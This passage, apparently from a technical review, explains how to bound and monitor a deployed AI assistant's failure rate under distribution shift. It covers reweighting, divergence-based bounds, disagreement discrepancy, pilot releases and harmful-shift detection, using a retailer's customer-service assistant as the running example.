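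The margin requires many more graded cases when the target is as low as 1%. Without a shift, their formula uses the fact that losses vary little when the target risk is low, and the retailer could set a first useful threshold after about 720 graded cases if none had a loss. The weighted formula does not use this fact. With the retailer's weights and a 5% error allowance, it would need about 350,000 cases. Hultberg and colleagues also ran a simulation with a 10% target and found that progress towards the target was slower under a shift.

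### When the weights are estimates

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows the deployment mix. In practice, the shares usually come from a sample of logs, which adds another source of error. With a few strata, the evaluator can put limits on the shares. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 logged questions contains 200 refunds and 200 billing disputes. If the evaluator assigns a quarter of the 5% error allowance to each share, each has an upper limit of about 23%. Using both limits raises the combined bound from 1.92% to 2.18%. This leaves half of the allowance for the failure-rate bounds, so they need about 17% more failure-free cases.

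This approach does not work for weights that depend on the full text of each question, because almost every text occurs only once. The evaluator can train a model to estimate how much more likely a text is in deployment than in the evaluation, but the guarantees above do not cover errors in those estimates. Hultberg and colleagues leave incorrect weights to future work, and *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the case of estimated weights as an open problem. An evaluator who can defend a limit on the density ratio, but not its exact values, needs a different kind of bound.

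Evaluators often cap the largest weights to make estimates less erratic. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* states that capping generally introduces bias, and this bias can make a system look safer than it is. If the retailer's evaluator caps the weights at 5, billing disputes count as 5% of deployment instead of 20%. The combined figure drops from 1.92% to 0.72%, which appears to meet the 1% limit even though the assistant has not improved.

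Predictions can help here too. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine human ratings from an evaluation with ratings by a language model, the "judge", to estimate how people would rate a system's outputs in deployment. They prompt the judge to answer as a person with particular characteristics, such as age or expertise, and train a second model to predict human ratings from the judge's rating and other information. Their estimate has two parts:

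average prediction in deployment + weighted average of (human rating − prediction) in evaluation.

The second part corrects the predictions wherever humans disagreed with them. The estimate is "doubly robust" because either good predictions or good weights can be enough to remove bias. If the predictions are right on average for each type of case, the correction averages zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the correction cancels the bias in the predictions.

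When the weights and the model's predictions are both wrong, their errors multiply. In the earlier example with two types of question, r_Q was 1.5% and the correct weight for billing disputes was 4. Suppose the evaluator uses a weight of 2 for them, and the model predicts a failure rate of 1% where the true rate is 3%. Weighting alone would give 0.9%, while the doubly robust estimate is 1.1%, which is still 0.4 percentage points too low. This shortfall is the product of billing disputes' share of test cases (10%), the weight error (2) and the prediction error (2 percentage points), so halving either error would halve it.

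Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which they controlled how far the evaluation differed from deployment and how often raters dropped out. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 conversations from the PRISM collection, with GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, each with 25 human ratings.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
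|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, two weighting models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, one weighting model | 100% | 93% | 86% |

*How often a 95% interval contained the true average rating, across all conditions.*

RePPI is an earlier method that combines human and model ratings but assumes no shift. The two doubly robust versions obtain the weights differently. One separately estimates the density ratio and the chance that a rater responds, then divides the first by the second, which is unstable when that chance is small. The other learns the combined weight directly. On PRISM, where ratings run from 1 to 100, weighting alone was off by an average of 25 points, compared with 0.5 for the better doubly robust version.

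Even that version fell short of 95% on the two datasets with real conversations. Most of the judge ratings in these tests were made by adding controlled errors to the "human" ratings. When Guerdan and colleagues used real language models as judges on DICES, the intervals were more reliable for judges that agreed more closely with people.

This guarantee is weaker than that of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, who also call their method doubly robust. If the weights are known, their bound holds at every sample size, however bad the predictions are. The method for LLM judges estimates its weights, so its intervals are approximate. They become accurate in large samples if the product of the two errors shrinks fast enough. They are not designed for an evaluator who stops early.

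### New types of question and changed failure rates

A new type of question breaks the overlap condition. Suppose 1% of live questions are about a loyalty scheme that the tests don't cover. A weighted average of the test results leaves these questions out. The evaluator has no evidence about them and must allow for the assistant failing every one, so the combined bound rises from 1.92% to 0.99 × 1.92% + 1% = 2.9%. Even if the other questions came in the same proportions as in the evaluation, where the bound is 0.35%, the total would pass 1% once new types made up more than about 0.65% of questions. Further testing of the old types would barely change this. If the share of new questions is unknown, the bound goes back to 100%.

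The failure rate within a stratum can also change when the mix of cases inside it changes. Suppose 90% of billing disputes in testing concern card payments, on which the assistant fails 2% of the time, and 10% concern gift cards, on which it fails 40% of the time. The rate for the stratum is 5.8%, within its bound of 8%. After Christmas, half of the disputes concern gift cards, and the rate rises to 21%. Billing disputes make up a fifth of all questions, so they alone now add 4.2 percentage points to r_Q, more than twice the combined bound of 1.92%.

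Making gift cards a separate stratum would solve this problem, but each new stratum needs its own tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how narrow a stratum can become, using the example of a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car. One "operational slice" covers a particular software version at urban junctions with traffic signals, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. The next speed band is a different slice. The paper's statistical model requires data from a fixed slice with a stable operational profile.

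The logs must also contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad study records that count the monitor's failures without distinguishing unnecessary braking from missed dangers. They find that these records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The retailer has a similar problem if its test records show only "pass" or "fail", because nobody can later reweight them by type of question.

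Wiesbrock offers a way to describe a complicated deployment, using automatic trains as the example. The evaluator specifies how common each condition is, such as a type of weather, and how the conditions depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and the evaluator can use these probabilities to draw representative tests or reweight old results. But ten conditions with five values each give almost ten million combinations. No evaluator can test them all separately, so the evaluator has to assume at some point that the failure rate within a group stays the same.

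Finer strata do not help if the correct answer to the same question changes, as it did when the retailer shortened its returns window. If the mix of questions has not changed, every weight is 1 and the weighted bound is the same as before.

Weighting can still help to detect such a change. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for medical prediction models that hospitals want to use on new patients. The new patients are reweighted to resemble those used to develop the model. If the model still does worse on the new patients, the measured differences between the two groups do not explain why. The model may have fitted its original data too closely, or the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes may have changed.

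They also report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients. In Dutch data on deaths after a heart-valve procedure, some models that looked poor overall did as well as expected on some groups once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. In other settings, models with acceptable average results did poorly on particular groups. The retailer could run the same checks on its assistant, but it would need graded answers to real customers.

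## When only the size of the shift can be limited

Weighting requires knowing the proportion of each type of question in deployment. Before launch, or when the differences don't fit into a few strata, an evaluator may know only a limit on how far Q is from P. The highest failure rate under any distribution within that limit is then an upper bound on r_Q. Statisticians call this distributionally robust evaluation.

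### Four measures and four bounds

Let a case be a customer's question, the assistant's answer and the answer's grade, and let w be the density ratio of a case. Suppose the evaluator has shown that r_P is at most 1%.

The simplest limit is on w itself. If no case is more than five times as likely in deployment as in evaluation, failures as a group can't be more than five times as common either:

r_Q = average over P of (w × B) ≤ 5 × r_P = 5%,

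where B is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV = largest value of |Q(A) − P(A)| over all events A.

"The assistant fails" is one such event, so a TV of at most 0.05 gives r_Q ≤ r_P + 0.05 = 6%.

The chi-squared divergence measures how much the density ratio varies:

χ² = average over P of (w − 1)².

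The gap r_Q − r_P equals the average over P of (w − 1) × (B − r_P). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares, so

r_Q ≤ r_P + √(χ² × r_P × (1 − r_P)).

If χ² is at most 1, the bound is 1% + √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 11%. Some papers, including *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), define the divergence as half of χ², so a limit of 1 on their scale gives a bound of about 15%.

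The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln w over deployment cases, in units called nats. Merging cases into broader groups never increases it, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. If the evaluator merges all cases into just two groups, failures and successes, a limit of 0.1 nats implies

r_Q × ln(r_Q/r_P) + (1 − r_Q) × ln((1 − r_Q)/(1 − r_P)) ≤ 0.1.

With r_P at 1%, the largest r_Q that satisfies this is about 8.1%.

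Cauchois and colleagues use the same reduction to two outcomes to make prediction ranges robust. Suppose the retailer wants its quoted delivery ranges to miss at most 5% of deliveries after any shift of up to 0.1 nats. The ranges must then be wide enough to miss only about 0.27% of past deliveries.

None of the four bounds can be improved without more information. In each case, some Q within the limit reaches the bound. That Q makes every failure more common by the same factor (5, 6, 11 or 8) and every success slightly rarer. The results can't be used to rank the measures, because each limit is on a different scale.

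### Converting the whole confidence sequence

Each formula's bound on r_Q rises with r_P until it reaches 100%, and then stays there. With a limit of 1, for example, the chi-squared bound reaches 100% when r_P is 50%. So if the limit on the shift is true, the converted bound is correct whenever the evaluation bound is. The evaluation bounds are all correct at once with probability at least 95%, so the converted bounds are too. The evaluator can still check after every case and stop at any time.

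| Limit on the shift | r_Q if r_P ≤ 1% | r_Q if r_P ≤ 0.3% | Failure-free tests to get r_Q below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 5 | 5% | 1.5% | 1,497 |
| Total variation at most 0.05 | 6% | 5.3% | no number is enough |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 11% | 5.8% | about 30,500 |
| KL at most 0.1 nats | 8.1% | 5.2% | about 18 million |

*Deployment bounds under each limit. The last column uses the bet on no failures.*

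Additional testing lowers the bound much more under some limits than others. Under the total variation limit, the bound never drops below 5%, because 5% of deployment could be something new that the assistant always gets wrong. The KL limit allows an extremely rare failure to become almost 60,000 times as common, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of w.

The 5% error allowance covers only the evaluation. If the limit on the shift is an estimate, the evaluator must add the chance that it is wrong. To keep the total at 5%, the evaluator could allow 2.5% for each, and would then need 368 failure-free cases instead of 299 to bring the evaluation bound below 1%. If the limit is a judgment with no known error rate, the 95% bound is conditional on that judgment being right.

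### Limits on inputs are not enough

The four bounds need a limit on the shift in whole cases, including outcomes, but the retailer's logs may show only the questions. When the retailer shortened its returns window in the earlier example, the questions stayed the same, so all four measures would show no shift in the inputs. But if 4% of customers ask about purchases affected by the change, another 4% of the assistant's answers are now wrong. A limit on the shift in inputs is enough only if the failure rate on each input is unchanged.

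An early bound by Ben-David and others (2007) includes this requirement as a separate term. As Redko and colleagues present it, a classifier's error in the new setting is at most its old error, plus the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, plus the average change in the correct answers. (Their total variation distance is twice the one used above.) Evaluators can't measure the last term without graded cases from deployment.

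Even the distance between the inputs is hard to measure. Redko and colleagues note that total variation cannot be estimated from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions. The retailer could compare the shares of broad topics, but by the data-processing inequality, merging questions into topics can hide part of the shift and cannot enlarge it. Billing disputes might stay at 10% of questions while disputes about gift cards replace disputes about card payments. Topic shares therefore give only a lower bound on the size of the shift, and the evaluator needs an upper bound.

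### How much shift a claim can survive

The size of a future shift is hard to state, so it is often more useful to start with a tolerable failure rate and calculate how large a shift would still keep the system within it. Suppose the retailer could tolerate a 3% failure rate for the first few weeks. With an evaluation bound of 1%, the claim that r_Q is at most 3% holds for any density ratio up to 3. It also holds if the total variation distance is at most 0.02, the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.04, or the KL divergence is at most 0.013 nats. If further testing lowers the evaluation bound to 0.3%, the claim holds for density ratios up to 10.

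This is a form of sensitivity analysis. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest shift, measured by KL divergence, that raises its average loss above a tolerated level. They argue that analysts can choose a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible divergence, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also calls such measures more intuitive. Namkoong and colleagues compare the idea to research on smoking, where people believed that smoking causes lung cancer partly because any hidden cause would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain the data.

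If each answer is scored only as pass or fail, stability depends only on r_P, so it is the same for any two assistants with the same failure rate. It can differ between them if each question is scored by the assistant's failure rate on that type of question and only the mix of types may change. Suppose one assistant fails on 1% of every type of question. Another always fails on lost-parcel claims, which make up 1% of the test questions, and never fails on anything else. Both have an r_P of 1%. No change in the mix can raise the first assistant's failure rate, but a shift of 0.013 nats can raise the second's to 3%.

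Namkoong and colleagues describe two models for predicting people's use of health care that were nearly equally accurate on data from 2015, the year they were built for, but differed widely in accuracy in later years. On the two problems they studied, the designs that their measure rated most stable kept performing well across a range of shifts. Stability is harder to estimate when the tolerated loss is far above the average loss, because the estimate then depends on the rarest cases with the highest losses.

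The KL divergence is infinite if deployment contains anything that the evaluation could never have produced, so this kind of stability covers only changes in how common the tested cases are. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) also allows the cases themselves to change. In one example, a classifier has a 1% error rate, and the task is to find the smallest shift that would raise it to 30%. The shift can make some cases more common, corrupt the data, or both.

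### What could justify a limit

A sensitivity analysis shows how large a shift would have to be to break the claim, but someone still has to argue that the real shift will be smaller. Past shifts are the most obvious evidence. If failures were twice as common in one dataset as in another, some cases must have had a density ratio of at least 2. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original procedures closely, and found that error rates rose by 50% to 100%. A claim that holds for density ratios up to 3 therefore has little margin, because even a careful attempt to repeat P can produce ratios of 2 or more. Cauchois and colleagues also propose a method, which they describe as heuristic, for estimating from data how much future shift is plausible.

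Experts can judge a limit only if they understand it, and few people can interpret 0.013 nats. A density ratio of at most 3 means that no group of conversations, however narrowly defined, is more than three times as common among customers as in the tests. A total variation distance of at most 0.02 means that no group's share differs between the two by more than 2 percentage points. Limits stated this way are easy to challenge. If 1% of test questions are about discount codes and a colleague expects 10% during the November sale, both limits are too low if the colleague is right.

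Restrictions on use can provide a firmer basis. Suppose the retailer sells the assistant to other shops under a contract that limits its use to questions about deliveries. If deliveries made up a third of the test cases, and the other shops' delivery questions resemble those in the tests, the density ratio is 3 for delivery questions and 0 for everything else. In general, a bound that allows density ratios up to 3 covers every part of P that makes up at least a third of it. The contract restricts the topic, but the evaluator still needs evidence that the other shops' delivery questions resemble those in the tests. Customers may still ask about other things, so the software should hand those questions to a person.

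### What ungraded deployment inputs add

The refund example showed that logs of ungraded messages can't determine the failure rate. An evaluator who makes an assumption about the correct answers can still use the logs to narrow the range of possible failure rates. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) does this for classifiers. The method would suit a model that decides whether to grant a refund, but not one that writes free-form replies.

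Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on test inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on deployment inputs. The disagreement discrepancy, Δ, is how often the two disagree in deployment minus how often they disagree in testing. If the critic's answers were correct, Δ would equal the increase in the original classifier's error rate. They assume that the true increase is no larger than Δ, because the critic is trained to make Δ large, while the correct answers don't depend on the original classifier.

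Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

deployment error ≤ test error + Δ + √((n_P + 4n_Q) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_P × n_Q)),

where n_P is the number of graded test cases and n_Q is the number of ungraded deployment cases. The test error and Δ are the values measured on these samples, and the last term allows for sampling error.

In the refund example, the assistant granted a refund whenever the customer mentioned a defect, and 20% of its test decisions were wrong. Messages mentioning a defect rose from 60% in testing to 84% in deployment. If a critic can see only whether a message mentions a defect, it gets the largest Δ by disagreeing with every refund the assistant grants. Δ is then 84 − 60 = 24 percentage points, and the bound is 44%, ignoring sampling error. The error rate was 12% if the cause was label shift and 23% if it was covariate shift, so the bound holds in both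 cases. But if the extra messages came from a fraud so widespread that no customer who mentioned a defect was owed a refund, the logs would look the same, yet at least 84% of decisions would be wrong and the bound would be false.

The assumption has to exclude such cases, and Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that it is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error. Their method restates the claim in a form they find easier to judge. An evaluator has to ask whether the shift could raise the model's error more under a simple critic's labels than under the true labels.

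They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with an error allowance of 1%. The critic could use either the model's final scores for each class or the richer features that the model computes them from.

| Method | Bound held | Average distance from true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic using final scores | 98.9% | 15 points |
| Critic using full features | 100% | 28 points |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 30% | 7 points |

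*Results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods, in percentage points of accuracy.*

Average Thresholded Confidence, the estimation method described earlier, came closer to the true accuracy on average but usually overestimated it. The disagreement bound failed more often for models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make test and deployment inputs look alike inside the model. With final scores, it held for only 75% of these models. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because a critic can't treat the two sets of inputs differently if it can't tell them apart.

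Later tests have been less favourable. Training the critic can't maximise disagreement directly, so it maximises a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the original substitute can miss the most damaging critic even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, which makes the bound too low. The paper's replacement found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported that their bound failed no more often than its error allowance, but in this replication, both versions of the bound failed more often than that when the allowance was small. Marchant and colleagues also deliberately altered deployment images to make the true error exceed the bound, and concluded from these experiments that its assumptions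 may not always hold in practice.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tries to make the bound tighter. Where test and deployment inputs overlap, the original method pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with the classifier on the same cases. *ODD* removes most of the pressure to disagree there, assuming that the classifier does no worse on these inputs in deployment than it did in testing. The bound's average distance from the true accuracy fell from 15 points to 12, but the bound held in only 93.4% of cases instead of the intended 99%. If the correct answers differ between testing and deployment, the bound needs an extra term that nobody can calculate without deployment labels. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work.

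*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses ungraded deployment inputs to set a standard for a classifier. For each rule in some family, the classifier must disagree with the rule on those inputs no more often than the rule makes mistakes in testing, plus a small amount. The classifier's deployment error is then at most the sum of that rule's testing and deployment errors, plus the same small amount. The bound is low if some rule in the family does well in both settings, but confirming that would again take deployment labels.

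None of this is precise enough for the retailer's 1% limit. With 10,000 graded tests, 10,000 logged messages and a 5% error allowance, the sampling term in Rosenfeld and Garg's formula is 2.7 percentage points. Bringing that term alone below 1 point would take almost 75,000 of each.

### Why bounds based on size are loose

Critics often call divergence bounds too pessimistic to use. In the earlier example with three types of question, the combined bound was 0.35% for the evaluation mix and 1.92% for the deployment mix. An evaluator who knew only the size of that shift, and not the share of each question type, would get much higher figures.

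| Measure | Size of this shift | Bound on r_Q |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 20 | 7% |
| Chi-squared | 3.84 | 12% |
| KL | 0.52 nats | 17% |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 30% |

*Bounds for the same change in the mix, using only its size.*

Three of these are higher than the 8% bound for an evaluator who knows nothing about the mix of strata but trusts the failure rate within each one. They are higher because a limit on size alone allows the whole shift to fall on the failures. The failure rates within the strata show where the failures are and how much the shift can add to them.

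Researchers have tried to fix this by ignoring differences that don't matter. Redko and colleagues describe the HΔH-divergence, which counts a difference between P and Q only if it changes how often two classifiers from a chosen family disagree. It is never larger than the total variation distance, and evaluators can estimate it from ungraded samples if the family is simple enough. Rosenfeld and Garg say the resulting bounds are still usually vacuous in practice, partly because they cover every classifier in the family even though the evaluator cares about only one.

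*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) starts from the observation that many large models do well on data very different from their training data. Theories based on distance can't explain this. If the retailer tests the assistant in English and customers write in Spanish, no message appears in both sets and the density ratio is infinite, yet the assistant may still work well.

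### Assumptions about what stays the same

Instead of limiting the size of the shift, Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume invariance, meaning that some way of describing the cases makes testing and deployment comparable. The description must keep everything needed to find the correct answer in testing and must place each deployment case close to some test case. Cases that it places close together must also have the same correct answer. For refunds, the number of days since delivery might be such a description, whatever language the message is in.

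The evaluator still has to find the right description, and the data needed depend on the situation. Suppose the right description is either the number of days since delivery or the price. In testing, every early request was for a cheap item and the retailer owed a refund, while every late request was for an expensive item and the retailer owed nothing, so either description fits the test data.

- If the tests had also included cheap items returned late, with no refund due, they would have ruled out price by themselves.
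- If deployment requests come at familiar times but for items far more expensive than any in the tests, the ungraded logs rule out price, because it does not place these requests close to any test case.
- If deployment brings early requests for expensive items and late requests for cheap ones, both the times and the prices are familiar. The two descriptions then give opposite answers, and only graded deployment cases can settle which is right.

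Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove when each kind of data is enough. In the last situation, a small number of graded cases may be enough, since they are only used to choose between descriptions. These results are about building an accurate classifier from a large amount of data, so they don't give the retailer a 95% bound for an assistant it has already built.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim take a causal approach in *External Validity* (2014). They call a result transportable if one can calculate it for a new population from experiments on the old population and observations of the new one. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every mechanism that may differ between the populations. Rules for such diagrams show whether the result is transportable and, if so, how to calculate it.

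One of their examples is applying the result of a Los Angeles trial in New York. If the only relevant difference between the cities is people's ages, the analyst reweights the effects at each age to match New York. But suppose the measured difference is in language skills, which vary with age but don't affect the outcome. If the ages in the two cities are the same and people in New York learn languages earlier, the result carries over unchanged, and reweighting by language would introduce an error. The retailer could make the same mistake by reweighting its tests for the share of messages sent from phones, if that share rose only because the retailer had launched an app.

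A diagram for the retailer would show that the season affects what customers ask and that company policy affects which answers are correct. If only the season differs, the evaluator can reweight the strata. If the returns policy has changed too, the evaluator must remeasure the failure rate on refund questions, but the results for order tracking still apply.

Evaluators can also combine the two approaches by limiting the size of the shift in one part of the process and assuming everything else stays the same. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) does this for medical models. In one of its examples, doctors may change which tests they order for patients of a given age and history, but the patients' ages stay the same. The method finds the worst case among such changes.

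Suppose the retailer knows the deployment mix and expects changes only within billing disputes, where it limits the density ratio to 2. The bound for billing disputes doubles from 8% to 16%, and the combined bound rises from 1.92% to 3.5%. But in the earlier gift-card example, the density ratio reached 5 and billing disputes alone added 4.2 percentage points to r_Q, so the 3.5% bound would have been false. A limit of 5 would have covered the change and given a combined bound of 8.3%.

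## Collecting evidence from deployment itself

In the gift-card example, the assumed limit on the density ratio was too low, and the retailer's bound was false. Grading answers to real customers would have made the assumption unnecessary, at least for the customers and weeks the grades covered.

### A random sample from a limited release

The retailer could begin by giving the assistant to a random 5% of its customers for two weeks. At 50,000 conversations a month overall, that is about 1,250. The evaluator draws 299 of them at random, and staff grade the answers. If staff find no failures, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that the assistant failed in fewer than 1% of the 1,250 conversations. The evaluator needs no density ratio or list of strata, because the sample comes from real use, with the live prompt, the live tools and the customers' own words.

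The bound depends on drawing the graded conversations at random. The calculation treats the 1,250 conversations as fixed, and the only random part is which ones the evaluator picks. The bound therefore holds even if one customer accounts for fifty of the 1,250. It would not hold if staff graded the first 299 conversations, or the 299 that were easiest to read.

Any claim beyond the pilot needs a new transfer assumption, with the pilot in place of P. Extending the result to the other 95% of customers in the same two weeks is fairly safe, because the retailer chose the pilot group at random. But a full launch could change how people behave. For example, news of a phrase that brings instant refunds might spread only once everyone has the assistant. Extending the result to the November sale means assuming that the season doesn't matter, and extending it to a Spanish website means assuming the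 same about language. These assumptions are often easier to defend than one that starts from template questions, because the prompt, the tools and the scorer can stay the same.

With a staged release, each claim doesn't have to be extrapolated as far. The retailer might go from 5% of customers to 20%, then 50%, then everyone, with a new sample at each stage. The four claims have to share the 5% error allowance, so each gets 1.25% and requires 437 failure-free cases instead of 299.

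The pilot itself can harm people. If the true failure rate is 5%, about 60 of the 1,250 conversations will go wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) says that large payment processors routinely use shadow deployment, in which a new model runs alongside the current one before it takes over. The retailer could do this by having the assistant draft replies that customers never see. That would protect customers, but it would not show how they respond to the assistant.

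### How a pilot sample can mislead

Many pilots rely on volunteers. If the volunteers are mostly loyal customers who want to track orders, the pilot can repeat the error in the first example, where a test set with too few billing disputes gave half the real failure rate. Reweighting by type of question fixes this only if volunteers and other customers ask equally difficult questions of each type, and loyal customers may well write clearer questions. Customer ratings have the same weakness, because customers choose whether to leave them.

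Missing grades also affect the bound. Suppose staff cannot grade 10 of the 299 sampled conversations because nobody knows whether the parcel arrived, and the other 289 are fine. An evaluator who drops the ten assumes that they fail no more often than the rest. Without that assumption, the evaluator has to count all ten as failures, and the 95% upper bound rises to about 5.6%.

Some failures come to light late. A customer may discover only at the end of the month that a promised refund never came. If the true failure rate is 1.5% and a third of failures surface within two weeks, an evaluator who grades everything at the end of the pilot will measure 0.5%. Grading only conversations old enough for their outcomes to be known avoids this undercount but delays the result. Solozobov calls the wait for outcomes the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, and sometimes years in medicine.

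The grader may also be wrong. Many companies use a language model as a judge because it is cheap enough to grade every conversation. If the judge misses 40% of failures and never flags a good answer, the measured failure rate will be 0.9% when the true rate is 1.5%. Even a perfect assistant would have a measured failure rate of 2% if the judge wrongly flagged 2% of good answers.

Human graders can correct the second error by checking the flagged answers. To find the missed failures, they must also check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 0.2% of conversations and staff confirm that every flag is a real failure. To show that the total is below 1%, the evaluator must show that missed failures make up less than 0.8%, which takes 373 passed answers with no failures among them. Without a judge, 299 human grades would have been enough. A judge can find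 failures quickly, but it doesn't reduce the human grading needed for an upper bound unless the evaluator already has evidence about how often it misses them.

### Fresh audits on a power grid

An evaluator who takes a new random sample in every period never has to rely on an old one. Manoharan (2026) applies this idea to electricity grids in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. Grid operators want to know whether the network would survive the loss of any single line. Fully simulating every possible loss takes too long to repeat after each control decision, so operators use a quick approximation to decide which losses look safe enough to skip.

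Manoharan first tried using historical data to set the cut-off for skipping, so that at most 15% of the skipped losses would overload another line. Manoharan tested this on three public test networks, with electricity demand raised beyond its historical range. On two of them, between 50% and 86% of the skipped losses caused an overload. A cut-off that adjusted itself to recent outcomes also exceeded the 15% limit on those two. The approximation had given many dangerous losses its safest score, so no cut-off could separate them from the harmless ones.

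For each control decision, the proposed method audits a random sample of losses by simulating them in full. It then sets the highest cut-off at which a 90% upper bound on the overload rate is at most 15%, and fully simulates every loss above it. A bad approximation adds computation but doesn't make the method unsafe, because the method then simulates every loss in full. Across thousands of simulated windows, the overload rate among unchecked losses exceeded 15% in 5.8% of windows on one network and in none on the others, within the 10% that the guarantee allows. For a single control decision, the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full simulations.

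Manoharan also replaced one policy for running the grid with a cheaper one that ignored line losses. The overall overload rate rose from 30% to 61%. Among unchecked line losses, the overload rate was 16.6% with the cut-off set under the old policy and 4.3% with fresh audits. However, the audits now saved only 16% of the simulations.

On a grid, all the cases in a window exist before the operator acts, so the audit protects the same cases it samples from. A chatbot's customers arrive one at a time and get their answers immediately. An audit of Monday's conversations bounds Monday's failure rate after the fact, and a claim about Tuesday again needs an assumption. A retailer that answers emails in overnight batches could copy the grid method by holding each batch until a random sample has passed. With a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, however, each batch would need 299 graded answers with no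 failures. The two smaller networks in Manoharan's study had the same difficulty, with too few possible losses to certify a limit of 1%, so the method simulated all of them.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

For a system that answers immediately, the evaluator can keep grading a random share of conversations and raise an alarm when the evidence of trouble is strong enough. An alarm triggered by every change in the data would go off too often, because many changes, such as a switch to Spanish, may do no harm.

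Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test whether the failure rate has risen, not whether the data have changed. They compute an ordinary upper bound U on the failure rate from the original evaluation, and a lower confidence sequence L_t on the failure rate in deployment after t graded cases. The alarm goes off when

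L_t > U + tolerance.

If the retailer has a 1% bound from testing and tolerates an increase of 1 percentage point, the alarm goes off once the evaluator is confident that the deployment rate is above 2%. Each of the two bounds gets half the error allowance. As long as the deployment rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. This holds for any kind of shift, provided the cases are independent. When the failure rate drifts, L_t applies to its running average, so a long period with few failures beforehand delays the alarm.

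They tried the method on image classifiers. In one experiment, they gave a network trained on clean handwritten digits images with several kinds of distortion, and tested for a 10-point rise in its error rate. They found no such rise on clean images. Only moving the digit within the picture did consistent harm, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the distortions. In another experiment, with photographs at three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently did harm. A test for any change in the images could not have separated these cases from the harmless ones. However, the tolerances of 5 and 10 points were much coarser than the retailer's 1% limit, and smaller rises take many more graded cases to detect.

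Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a betting game instead of two bounds. They test whether the expected loss at every step, given everything seen so far, is within the limit, rather than whether a running average is. They play one game for each possible setting of a decision threshold and drop a setting when the gambler's wealth against it is large enough. The retailer could use this method to monitor several hand-over rules at once. If it has to drop every rule, the assistant itself needs attention. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each rule separately, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who keeps switching to whichever rule currently looks best.

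### Monitoring without grades

Both methods need the true outcome of each sampled case. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) avoid this need during deployment by training a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. They count a case as a likely error when the prediction exceeds a cut-off chosen using graded data. In deployment, they monitor the share of likely errors and raise an alarm when it has clearly grown.

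The second model can be rather poor at predicting the main model's errors. Amoukou and colleagues ran tests on house price, bicycle rental, credit and health data. They deliberately trained the main models on too few examples from certain groups, then brought those groups back to simulate a shift. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the flags still caught between 40% and 90% of the large ones. In calibration, less than 20% of the flags were false. After the shift, that share almost always stayed below 25%, though it occasionally reached 40%.

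Amoukou and colleagues' limit on false alarms rests on the assumption that, on average, the share of cases the second model wrongly flags in deployment never exceeds the share in the original data. If customers begin to use slang that makes the second model flag good answers, the assumption fails and a false alarm may follow. They do not claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

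Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend this to models that keep adapting to new inputs during use. They use the model's own uncertainty instead of a second model and reset the cut-off on the original graded data each time the model changes. Their assumption is somewhat weaker, because extra false flags do no damage if the monitor misses at least as many real failures. They report that the monitor reliably detected harmful changes without raising false alarms across a range of datasets and adaptation methods.

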